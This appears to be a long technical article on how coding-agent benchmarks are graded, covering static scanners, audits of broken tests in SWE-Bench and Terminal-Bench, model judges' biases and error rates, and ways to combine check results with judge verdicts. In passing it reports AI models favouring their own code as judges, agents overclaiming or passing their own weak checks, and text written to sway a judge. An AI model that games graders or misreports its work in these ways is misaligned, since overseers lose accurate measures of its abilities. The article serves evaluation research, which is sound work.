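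Adding a second scanner may not help much. In *SecDrift* (2026), Bandit flagged 515 programs, and Semgrep flagged 363 of those and no others. Requiring two scanners to agree does reduce false alarms. When Firouzi and Ghafari counted only the flags that Semgrep and CodeQL shared, precision rose to 76%, but recall fell to 30%.

The worst published figure needs some care. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, report that six scanners missed 88 of 90 flaws that a mathematical solver had proved, and that the other two were caught only because an unrelated rule objected to something else in the code. Many of the missed flaws resemble this line of C, which reserves memory for `n` whole numbers:

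```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes 4 bytes. If `n` is 2³⁰ + 1, the program needs 2³² + 4 bytes, but 32-bit arithmetic wraps around at 2³², so the program reserves only 4. The solver assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but on an ordinary 64-bit computer this product doesn't wrap, so a scanner might reasonably not flag it. The authors also founded the company whose tool found the 90 flaws, and a comparison limited to flaws that one tool found will favor that tool.

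Scanners can do much better when the rule fits the task. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used CodeQL to look for particular weaknesses rather than for anything suspicious. Manual checks of 40 CodeQL verdicts agreed with 37, and the other three were one false alarm and two misses. The sample is small, but it supports choosing a rule for the weakness a task is about. A general scan is more useful as a list of places for a reviewer to look than as a pass/fail test.

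### What OpenAI's audits found

The largest audits of coding benchmarks concern execution tests, not static checks. OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which estimated that 30% of the benchmark is broken, covered its 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, based on the instructions, the tests and some model attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its codebase, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both counts exclude any broken tasks the filter missed.

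OpenAI sorts the faults into four categories. Each has a counterpart among static checks:

| Fault in SWE-Bench Pro | Meaning | Static check with the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They enforce details that the prompt leaves open | A search for one particular function name |
| Underspecified prompt | It omits a requirement that the agent couldn't infer | A required file at an unstated path |
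| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete fix can pass | A required file that may be empty |
| Misleading prompt | It points to the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests | A prompt that names one path and a check that looks at another |

Static checks have the same kinds of fault as tests, but the percentages for tests don't apply to them. A static check may be less likely than a test to break because of a slow machine, but its coverage is worse because it doesn't run the program.

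The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers labeled these the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) for the agent pipeline. The false passes these tests allow are probably harder to find than false failures, because the reviewer has no error message to investigate and has to notice that a test is missing.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 tasks, found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. This figure is easy to misquote as a rate for the whole benchmark, but OpenAI chose those 138 because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark, and the other 362 were not examined. Tests that enforced unstated details affected 35.5% of the 138, and tests for features outside the task description affected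 18.8%. In one task of the second kind, the original code change had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and the tests check all three although the description mentions only one.

Unfair tests can also favor some models over others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that wasn't trained on those notes would have had to guess the parameter.

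Aggarwal and Hu looked for overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified and the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Two models read each task's description and tests, and a task was flagged only if both judged that some reasonable fix would fail. They flagged 23% of the Verified tasks and 35% of the Pro tasks. On tasks where earlier evidence had settled whether the tests were too strict, they flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the others. A model then loosened the tests for the flagged Verified tasks, and 61% of 2,186 previously rejected patches passed, compared with 29% of rejected patches when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Some of the patches that passed may still be wrong, because loosening a test can also let in bad work.

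### CORE-Bench and Terminal-Bench

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after a change of scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent) and repairs to the grading and task wording. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account by the benchmark's own team, reports that the new scaffold alone raised the score to 78%. The other 17 points came when the team accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and removed a ninth task because its dataset had disappeared from the web.

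The grader rejected the rounded answer 96.12 because of how it allowed for variation between runs. The team had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next result. The usual formula is x̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n), where x̄ is the average of the n runs, s measures how much they varied and t is a constant. If all three runs give the same number, s is zero and the interval contains only that number. The grader was therefore strictest on the most predictable tasks, where it rejected harmless rounding.

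The team hadn't noticed the problem because the best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new, and only a capable agent gets far enough to reach a correct answer by an unexpected route. The repairs also make scores harder to compare, because on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, only the top entry has a manually validated score, while the others still have automatic ones.

Terminal-Bench had other faults besides the missing file path. Version 2.1 (2026) corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine relied on something on the internet that had changed since release. Eight had too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match the tests, including one that asked for a PostgreSQL query but tested for Spark SQL, a different dialect. *Benchmarks as Software*, a study of the same repairs,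 found that they raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed the agents' ranking. The old scores were therefore reasonable for ranking the agents, even though they were a poor measure of how much the agents could do.

### How to test a check

When a mechanical check gives a wrong verdict, people tend to blame the agent first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 grader faults that its team found while building a set of tasks on reviving old software, 24 of them false fails. In all but one case, the team had first blamed the model. Four trials catch many such faults before they affect a score.

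One way to test a check is to confirm that the reference solution passes it. Arjmandi (2026) did this on a private set of 256 tasks in *Harness or Model?* and caught a faulty reference patch. But this can miss an error when the reference and the check share a mistake. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a pattern that recognizes valid IP addresses. Its reference solution wrongly accepts some addresses with leading zeros, such as 192.168.01.1, but still passes because the tests include no such address.

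**The untouched code should fail.** This test would expose the `make docs` check, but it doesn't work for prohibitions. The original `shelf` has no new dependency, so it rightly passes a rule against adding one. Testing such a rule requires a deliberately bad patch, such as one that adds a dependency. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also made wrong candidates in *Veritas* by deleting one added line from a reference patch. They then tested the graders by removing one check at a time and seeing whether any candidate's verdict changed. If no verdict changes, the check is redundant or the trial set lacks the mistake the check is meant to catch.

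**A different valid solution passes.** The reference solution can't reveal that a check is too narrow, because the author usually wrote the check with that solution in mind. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), one task is to extract passwords from recorded network traffic. The reference solution uses `ettercap`, while agents used `tshark` and Python, with no important commands in common. The grader correctly accepted both approaches because it checked only the result. Failed attempts are a good source of alternative solutions. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends turning the log of a failed attempt into a script and stepping through it to see whether the agent or the test was at fault.

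*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applied this trial systematically in an audit of 2,265 tasks. For every suspicious line in a test, an AI agent wrote a patch that followed the instructions but differed from the reference on that point, then ran the tests on it. The audit counted a test as too strict only if it rejected such a patch. Repair was harder than detection. Only 184 of 588 attempts to add the missing requirement to the instructions succeeded. After any repair, the author should run the bad patches again, because a looser check may accept them.

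A mechanical check should give the same verdict each time it runs on the same code. If the verdict changes, the fault is in the grader or its machine. Runs that agree on one day can still differ later, as the nine Terminal-Bench tasks with outside dependencies show, so it is worth rerunning the reference solution every few months. Static checks also need rerunning, since a new version of a linter may add rules.

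Arjmandi's graders passed trials with the reference, the untouched code and repeated runs, but the first full round of grading still produced 85 grader errors and 29 timeouts because the grading machine's disk was full. After clearing space and regrading those 114 attempts, Arjmandi had 792 verdicts and no grader errors. The trials also didn't show whether the checks were too narrow. About 30 of the tasks depend on exact internal names, but nobody recorded which ones, so Arjmandi couldn't measure the effect on the results.

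A grader therefore needs a separate result for its own failures. The earlier search for `eval(` lacks one. If `src/` doesn't exist, `grep` exits with code 2 to signal an error, and the exclamation mark turns that into a pass. This version keeps the three outcomes apart:

```sh
grep -rq "eval(" src/
case $? in
  0) echo "fail"  ;;
  1) echo "pass"  ;;
  *) echo "error" ;;
esac
```

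## How do model judges give wrong verdicts on code?

A text search for `eval(` wrongly matches comments because it can't tell them from code. A model judge can, but it may overlook a line, add a requirement of its own, or prefer a kind of code that the user doesn't want. It may also give a different verdict if it judges the same patch again.

### What judges value

Without a rubric, a judge has to use its own criteria for good code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method for comparing judges' choices with developers'. The study used about 500 pairs of answers from each of three settings: code completion in an editor, edits to highlighted code, and chat. A developer had already picked the better answer in each pair. Thirteen judges then chose from the same pairs, seeing each pair in both orders.

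The best judge in each setting matched the developer's choice on 56% to 68% of the pairs where the judge's own choice stayed the same when the order changed. Guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the developer on 68.1% of the completions where its choice was consistent, but on only 55.6% of all completions. Developers also sometimes disagree with each other. On 30 pairs per setting, the majority choice of a group of annotators matched the original developer's 67% to 83% of the time. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

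To explain why judges and developers chose differently, Mittal and colleagues had a model mark which answer in each pair was better on qualities such as clarity and error handling. They then fitted separate logistic regressions to the developers' choices and to each judge's choices to estimate how much weight each quality carried. For completions, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code fits its stated function, and less to clarity. In one example, a function counts, for each day, the consecutive days just before it when the share price was no higher than on that day. One completion sets the first day's answer explicitly, and the other leaves it to the general loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges that chose consistently preferred the other. In chat, judges favored longer explanations and gave too little weight to details specific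 to the developer's problem.

A rubric can fix part of this, because a maintainer who cares about clarity can make it a criterion. The judge then only has to decide whether the code meets that criterion.

### Checking one criterion at a time

Checking whether a criterion is met is still hard when the evidence is a long transcript. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 843 criteria for coding agents. The transcripts averaged 49,400 tokens (word fragments). Two groups of people labeled every criterion separately, and the researchers then settled the disagreements.

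Agents had met 698 of the 843 criteria, so a judge that accepted everything would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. On this measure, a judge that accepts everything scores 50. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 89.4, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 86.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 85.0. The two human groups scored 94.8 and 86.2 against the final labels, so the best judge was about as reliable as a trained person.

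Judges often accepted partial evidence. One criterion required the agent to parameterize similar tests, which means writing one test that runs on several inputs. GPT-5.4 found some parameterized tests and accepted the work, although other tests still repeated each other. Judges also added requirements that weren't in the criteria, which *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* calls overcorrection. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while the Gemini and Claude judges were more likely to overlook a missing step. On average, only 20.6% of these three judges' errors overlapped.

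### What the judge can see

A judge can also fail because the evidence isn't in front of it. The table gives invented examples of what can go wrong when a judge scores the `shelf` task:

| The judge has | Possible error |
|---|---|
| The patch only | It rejects a call to `book_to_fields()` because the patch doesn't show that function |
| The patch and the repository | It accepts code that looks right but crashes with the installed version of Python |
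| The output of checks | It accepts the export because every test passed, though no test used a title with a comma |
| The transcript | It misses one bad edit among hundreds of steps, or gives credit for a plan that the agent never carried out |
| Tools to run the code | It runs a poor test and trusts the result |

Model judges can give wrong verdicts when they can't see all the relevant code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), judges rejected some correct code because it used elements they couldn't see, including parts of Java's standard library. The reviewer in *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code, receives each diff cut off at 50,000 characters, so it can't see a fault after that point. However, it also receives a report of how much each bug changed the program's measured performance, which it could hardly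 work out by reading the code.

A judge that can run the code can find out whether an exported file opens, but it has to choose what to run and may choose checks that miss the fault. Coding agents have the same problem when they check their own work. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that 81% to 100% of commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the checks the agents ran themselves. Stricter tests can also reject good patches. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which runs agent-written tests on patches known to be good or bad, the setup that caught the most bad patches accepted only 50.2% of the good ones.

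There is little direct evidence on how much running the code improves a judge's verdicts. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) compares five judges that gather their own evidence and finds uneven gains on three benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly measure agreement with preferences, so they don't show how well a judge finds missing evidence.

### Judges compared with test results

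Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how often judges that only read disagree with execution tests. The judges saw the repository's name, the bug report and the patch. They assessed 8,743 patches by 35 agents for 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the median across agents:

| Judge | Failed patches it accepted | Passing patches it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
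| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

These error rates inflate agents' scores. If an agent solves half of its tasks, a judge with GPT-5 mini's error rates will pass about 76% of them. The judge that Shi and colleagues tested accepted only 31% of invalid patches. Its corrected rubric may have helped, but the lower rate could also come from the different patches or from their human labels.

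Some of these apparent errors come from faulty tests, since OpenAI's audit found serious problems in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified. Li gave GPT-5.5 the maintainers' fix and the tests, and asked it to review a sample of patches without seeing any verdicts. Its verdict differed from the test result on 41 of 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted. But when Li adjusted for such test errors, the average rate of false passes fell by only 2 to 4 points per judge. No human has checked GPT-5.5's reviews. Tests also pass some patches that are wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three repair systems in which 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong.

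On the same tasks, judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern among eight configurations of OpenHands, a different agent scaffold. This can make an agent appear to improve when it hasn't. When one agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to a new scaffold version and a higher effort setting, its success rate on the tests fell by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Its success rate according to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts rose by 9.6 points.

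An obvious suspect is the agent's closing message, which may persuade a judge that bad work is good, but Li found no sign of this. In a randomized experiment with 21 agents and 100 tasks, adding the message changed the acceptance of failed patches by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, depending on the judge. (Text written specifically to influence a judge is a different matter.)

Judges and fixed checks can also disagree because they apply different standards. Li had model judges compare two customer-service agents whose official score depends only on the final state of a database. In the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 9.0 points on that score, but the judge GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8. Claude often called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbids but which doesn't affect the database score. When GPT-6 Sol rejected a Claude conversation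 that had passed the database check, it cited that rule nearly a third of the time. Whether those rejections are errors depends on whether the rule matters to the company.

### Preference for a style or for a model's own work

People often suspect model judges of rewarding code that only looks thorough. *The effort halo*, a post by Faros AI, which sells code evaluations, reports judge scores for failed patches that seven models wrote for tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model's average was between 0.68 and 0.87 out of 1. Even among patches that passed no tests, those from a model that solved 16% of the tasks scored higher than those from a model that solved 33%.

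Faros AI suspects that the overall way each agent structures its code misleads the judge, but it reached this explanation only by ruling out others. Simple polish doesn't seem to be the cause, because when Faros AI added logging, error handling and comments to 149 failed Python patches without repairing them, the average score fell by 0.05. Adding or removing comments alone made almost no difference.

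Another possible explanation is that the broken tests in SWE-Bench Pro fail some good patches, which may deserve their high scores. Looking only at patches that pass no tests doesn't rule this out, because one unguessable name can stop every test from running, as in the Pylint task. Faros AI looked for near-correct patches that failed every test because of something like a broken import, and found them in only about 1% of high-scoring failures. But it ran that check on SWE-bench Verified, where it had kept the full test logs.

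Evidence that models favor their own work is stronger. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned 5,685 hidden tests for 177 programming problems into criteria, then asked 12 models whether their own and other models' code would pass. For each judge, they divided how often it wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no preference. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

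GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge can be this accurate and still have such a high ratio if it is almost never wrong about other models' code. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20. A model that misunderstood a problem while writing the code may misunderstand it again while judging, so the ratio isn't necessarily a sign of favoritism. In either case, using a different model as the judge avoids the problem or at least reduces it. Some of the problem may remain if the two models are from the same family, because some judges also favored those models.

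Earlier studies of judge bias used models that are now old. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* found that every judge it tested underrated code written by people. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o by renaming variables to random strings and inserting a function that did nothing.

### Reruns and new versions

How much a judge's verdicts vary between runs depends on the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 attempts eight times each on whether the agent had admitted to leaving a code review incomplete, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. When Li's judges reassessed the same patches later, 89% to 92% of their verdicts stayed the same. Verdicts vary more in close comparisons. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which compares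 two chat models of similar strength, 21.2% of individual outcomes changed on an identical rerun, but the total moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because most of the changes canceled out. A benchmark average can therefore be fairly stable even when a single verdict isn't reliable enough to justify rejecting a patch.

Fixing the model's version doesn't remove this variation, as Ayyagari (2026) found in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Possible causes include rounding differences on the provider's hardware and the other requests it is processing at the same time, but Ayyagari didn't test them.

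Changing the judge's version usually affects verdicts more than rerunning the same version does. The studies of this effect used work other than code, so its size on code is unknown. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) followed five updates of models that score essays. Agreement rose after two updates, fell after two and showed no clear change after the fifth. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), switching to new versions of three open models changed which items ranked in the top 30% by 12 to 35 percentage points more than a rerun did. New versions come out often. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) counts five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, and recommends reporting the judge's version and rechecking any pass mark for each new one. A benchmark that changes its judge should also regrade old attempts so that old and new scores can be compared.

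### Which remedies work?

Asking the judge about one criterion per call and taking a few repeated votes are common remedies, and both have measured benefits on code. Peng and colleagues tested them on about 170 of their coding criteria with six models, which did not include their three best judges.

Putting several criteria in one call to the judge saves money because it reads the transcript only once, but every model tested did worse with four or five criteria per call. With two, balanced accuracy fell by 1.9 points for Seed 2.0 Pro and 20.0 points for Kimi K2.6. With five, it fell by 35.4 points for GLM-5.1. The sample is small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

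The same instruction can help one judge and harm another. Telling judges to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The best wording also depends on which kind of error is worse. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a judge tuned to keep poor patches away from busy engineers. In a test, it rejected 72 unacceptable patches and 11 acceptable ones.

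Repeated votes reduce errors only on criteria that a judge usually gets right. Suppose a judge is right about a criterion with probability p each time, independently of its other votes. The majority of three votes is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p is 0.8, the majority is right with probability 0.896, so voting nearly halves the error rate. But if the judge usually misreads the criterion and p is only 0.2, the majority is right with probability 0.104, so voting makes a wrong verdict more likely.

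Peng and colleagues found that majority voting can help or hurt a model judge. Five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points, and most models gained little from further votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. On about a fifth of the criteria, it was wrong more often than right. On those criteria, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time, and the majority of five verdicts was right 4.4% of the time.

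Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In Li's customer-service experiment, the judges' biases pointed in opposite directions, and requiring three of the four to accept brought the comparison between the two agents within 3 points of the official result. On code, all three judges tended to accept strong agents' failures. When Li compared successive versions of an agent, the majority verdict was off by 4.3 points on average, a larger error than two of the three judges made alone. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which doesn't cover code, the median score of three judges repeated all 83 confident errors made by a different type of model.

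There is some evidence for letting a judge answer "unknown", though it comes from a weak judge. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested a system that picks the correct one of two programs by breaking its opinion of each into small claims and checking them separately. The system was right on 20.7% of pairs and mostly declared a tie, often because it had used the same questions for both programs. When it withheld a verdict in those cases, it answered about half of the pairs and was right on 36.9% of the ones it answered. But the same small models answered every pair and were right on 73.4% when asked directly which program was correct. A grader should record an "unknown" answer separately, as it should its own errors, and pass the case to a person or a test.

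The result also suggests that breaking a verdict into claims and checking each one helps only if the claims would be false for a bad program. Requiring a judge to quote the lines behind its verdict makes the verdict easier to check, and a deterministic program can confirm that the lines exist. But none of these studies measured whether quoting makes the verdict more accurate.

The benefit of a reference solution is also unmeasured, because none of these studies ran the same judge with and without one. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports that a judge of kernel patches agreed about 90% of the time with people who had compared patches for 79 bugs with the developers' own fixes. That agreement is encouraging, but a judge with a reference may reject a good patch for taking a different approach, as an overly strict test would.

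Correcting a judge's scores for its known error rates can exaggerate a false difference between two agents. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of an old agent's good patches and 60% of its bad ones. If the judge accepts a share q of all patches, the usual estimate of the true success rate is (q − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.6). Now suppose the old agent and a new one both solve half of their tasks, but the new agent's bad patches are more convincing and the judge accepts 66% of them. The judge then accepts 75% of the old agent's patches and 78% of the new agent's, a false gain of 3 points. The correction turns these figures into 50% and 60%, a false gain of 10 points.

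Li applied this correction to 20 pairs of agent versions with each of the three judges. It made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends running the tests for both versions on a random sample of tasks instead. Adding the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks can make the estimate more precise, but with 80 tested tasks this narrowed the margin of error by only about 5%.

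## How are the two kinds of verdict combined into one grade?

The `shelf` rubric produces eight verdicts, some from fixed code and some from a model judge, but most benchmarks report one number per attempt. That number can depend heavily on how the verdicts are combined. For example, a patch that breaks the release build but meets the other seven criteria scores 0.88 if all eight verdicts count equally, and zero if a failed build blocks all credit.

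Benchmarks combine the two kinds of verdict in four main ways. They require code to pass the mechanical checks before its quality score counts, average the checks with the judge's marks, give the check results to the judge as evidence, or use a rule to select the cases the judge must settle. Many benchmarks use more than one of these methods.

### Gates first, then quality

In the PETSc evaluation, a program that fails a gate, for example because it doesn't compile, scores zero without a model judging it.

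Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, add a level between a gate and an ordinary criterion. Engineers who know the codebases wrote the benchmark's 100 tasks, and each task's grader computes the score in three steps:

1. If any gate fails, the score is 0. One such gate is that the agent must leave the repository's own tests untouched.
2. Otherwise, the grader multiplies each criterion's mark, from 0 to 1, by its weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1.
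3. If the attempt missed a criterion that the author marked as a blocker, the grader reduces any total above a cap, for example 0.60, to that cap.

Missing a blocker here caps the score, whereas in FrontierCode it reduces the score to zero. With a cap of 0.60, a patch that misses a blocker gets 0.60 if it would otherwise have earned 0.85, and its score is unchanged if it earned 0.40.

The argument for partial credit is that pass/fail grading hides real differences on hard tasks. Four of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so pass/fail grading would have made them look almost the same. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

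Before release, the unchanged code must fail every weighted criterion. Unchanged code passes rules against breaking something, so those rules have to be gates, which carry no weight. If they carried weight in the `shelf` rubric, unchanged code would score 6/13.

Model judges play almost no part in ExpertCrowd-SWE. Only ten tasks use one, and judged criteria make up 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight. The judge has a much larger share in Li, Li and colleagues (2026), *ClawEnvKit*, a system that automatically generates tasks for general-purpose agents, including some coding and command-line work. Its formula is:

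score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

A mechanical check sets safety to 0 if the agent called a forbidden action or wrote a forbidden word, and to 1 otherwise. If safety is 0, the whole score is 0. Completion is a weighted sum of fixed checks and a judge's mark. Robustness is the share of injected service errors that the agent recovered from.

Li and colleagues limit the judge to 55% of the completion score, or 65% in tasks that depend on files, to keep most of each score deterministic. Completion counts for 0.8 of the total, so the judge can determine up to 44% of the total score, or 52% in tasks that depend on files. Its influence on comparisons between models is larger, because every model averaged 100% for robustness, which added 0.2 to nearly every attempt that passed the safety gate, regardless of the quality of the work.

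A model's verdict can also be a condition for passing. In the test-writing tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), the agent has to list every test it added, and a model judge checks that the list is accurate. Fixed code then checks that the tests pass on the working code and fail when the code under test is replaced with a stub that does nothing. Finally, the judge decides whether the tests cover all the required gaps. An attempt must pass all three stages. The judge also assesses where the tests are and whether they follow the project's conventions, but those verdicts don't affect the result.

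Gates suit requirements that nothing else can make up for, but a wrong verdict at a gate is final. If the build fails because the grading machine has run out of disk space, a perfect patch scores zero without going to a judge.

### A single average

The simplest way to use everything is to average it. *OmniStepBench* (2026) gives the general form for tasks that need both kinds of grader:

score = w × automated score + (1 − w) × judge's score

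The task's author fixes w in advance.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain average to evaluate coding assistants in conversation. The first release has 16 scenarios, many based on interviews with programmers about their recent work. A language model plays the user in each scenario twice, once relaxed and once mildly rude, so each agent produces 32 transcripts.

The quality index is the plain average of the formal verification pass rate and five marks from a model judge, GPT-5.4. For formal verification, fixed code checks each transcript and the resulting files with verifiers chosen for the scenario. These can confirm that the agent changed the right files and no others, run the tests or a build, search for a text pattern, or look for errors with static analysis. A scenario passes only if every verifier passes. The judge marks the end result, compliance with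 instructions, avoidance of pitfalls such as loops and missing checks, pleasantness, and use of tools. For Claude Opus 4.7 in the agent made by the team's company, Explyt, the index is (81.2 + 94 + 75 + 64 + 92 + 83) / 6 = 81.5.

Two agents can reach the same average in very different ways. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two agents:

| | Explyt's agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | 81.2 | 90.6 |
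| End result | 66 | 80 |
| Instructions | 62 | 62 |
| Pitfalls | 56 | 55 |
| Pleasantness | 73 | 75 |
| Tool use | 83 | 58 |
| **Quality index** | **70.2** | **70.1** |

Claude Code passed formal verification on three more of the 32 transcripts and produced better results, but it used its tools much worse. Most people care more about the finished work than about how neatly an agent calls its tools, so they would probably not consider this a tie.

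Podivilov and colleagues computed correlations across 15 agents to see how the qualities trade off. The raw scores all correlate positively, because strong agents tend to do well at everything. The team therefore divided each score by the agent's quality index to show what share of the agent's total each quality contributes. The shares of formal verification and pleasantness had a correlation of −0.74. Some negative correlation is automatic, since a larger share for one quality leaves less for the others, but for six otherwise unrelated qualities that vary equally it would be only about −0.2. The −0.74 is uncertain with only 15 agents, but it suggests that passing the checks and being pleasant to work with are quite different strengths. In an average, a high score on one can offset a low score on the other.

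Equal weights also don't give equal influence. If one agent whose provider had technical problems is excluded, pleasantness scores range from 36 to 92, while formal pass rates range only from 62.5 to 90.6. The pleasantness range is about twice as wide, so pleasantness can do more to move an agent up or down the ranking. Between repeated runs of the same agent, formal verification has more influence. Across five runs of GLM-5.1, it accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the index, because 16 of the 32 scenarios passed on some runs and failed on others. Each such change moves the formal pass rate by 3.1 points and the index by about 0.5.

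Changing the judge changes a blended score too. In *EvoClawBench*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 12 of their 100 tasks that blend automated checks with a judge's rubric. They replaced only the judge's part of the score for 36 graded outputs. With one alternative judge, the new totals correlated with the originals at 0.997. With GPT-5.4 mini, the correlation was 0.951, and one total changed by 0.40. As in the PETSc comparison, these correlations overstate how closely the judges agree, because the totals share an automated part.

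Nobody has a good general method for choosing the weights. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), where model judges score everything, the category that covers the build, formatting and tests counts for 0.10 of the total, half as much as code quality. *EvalBuilder* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed a scoring scheme by trial. In one round, the agent tried seven sets of weights and compared the resulting scores with reference scores. Its final scheme weighted three components 45/30/25. This comparison does test the weights, but they may not fit a different set of answers.

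### Check results as evidence for the judge

In sudo L7, the output of the tests goes to the judge and never directly into the score. The process has four steps:

1. When the agent finishes, software captures the transcript and all the agent's changes. For 44 of the 60 tasks it also runs fixed checks, usually the repository's own tests and sometimes a linter, a type checker or a hidden test. It flags failures that existed before the agent started.
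2. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, receives this material with the criteria and some notes from the task's author about the codebase. It can also run the code itself.
3. For each criterion the judge returns "pass", "partial" or "fail" and cites its evidence, such as a file or a moment in the transcript.
4. Fixed code looks up how severe each criterion is and applies the pass rule.

Each criterion has one of four severities: crux (the point of the task), critical, major or minor. An attempt passes only if every crux and critical criterion gets a "pass". The judge never receives the severities. Heiner and colleagues point out that this lets them apply a different pass rule to the stored verdicts without grading anything again. It probably also makes the judge fairer, since a judge told that one verdict would fail an otherwise excellent attempt might be less likely to give it.

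One task shows why passing tests don't count as a score. The user of a charity app asked for a way to split a donation between several organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure for this, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and Opus had come across the relevant code. The app ended up with two systems for one feature. A score based on tests would have been perfect, but the rubric covers whether the agent pointed out the existing feature. Of the benchmark's 374 gating criteria, 203 concern something other than whether the code works.

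This design can also keep a bad test from lowering the grade of good work. If a test fails only because it expects a function name that the task never stated, a judge that reads the failure and the code can recognize that. But the judge may also explain away a real failure, and this design has no gate to prevent that. Heiner and colleagues don't report how often the judge overrules a failing test, which would be the most useful thing to know about this design.

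*Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) uses fixed code to score whatever it can. A model judge sees the same evidence and scores only what exact checks can't cover, such as tone, organization or the quality of a summary. ClawEnvKit's judge also receives a log of the service calls the agent made, so that it won't reward actions the agent only described.

### A rule finds the cases and a model settles them

Suppose `shelf` has a rule against leaving debugging output in the code. A text search for `print(` finds every line that might break the rule, but a command-line program also has to print its normal output. A model can look at just those lines and decide which ones print debugging output.

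Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, use this method for part of a benchmark on whether coding agents follow standing instructions, such as those in a project's `CLAUDE.md` file. They ran 12 models three times on 60 tasks and graded each applicable rule separately. The author of each rule chose one of six ways to check it:

| Method | Share of verdicts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 68.5% | 72.6% |
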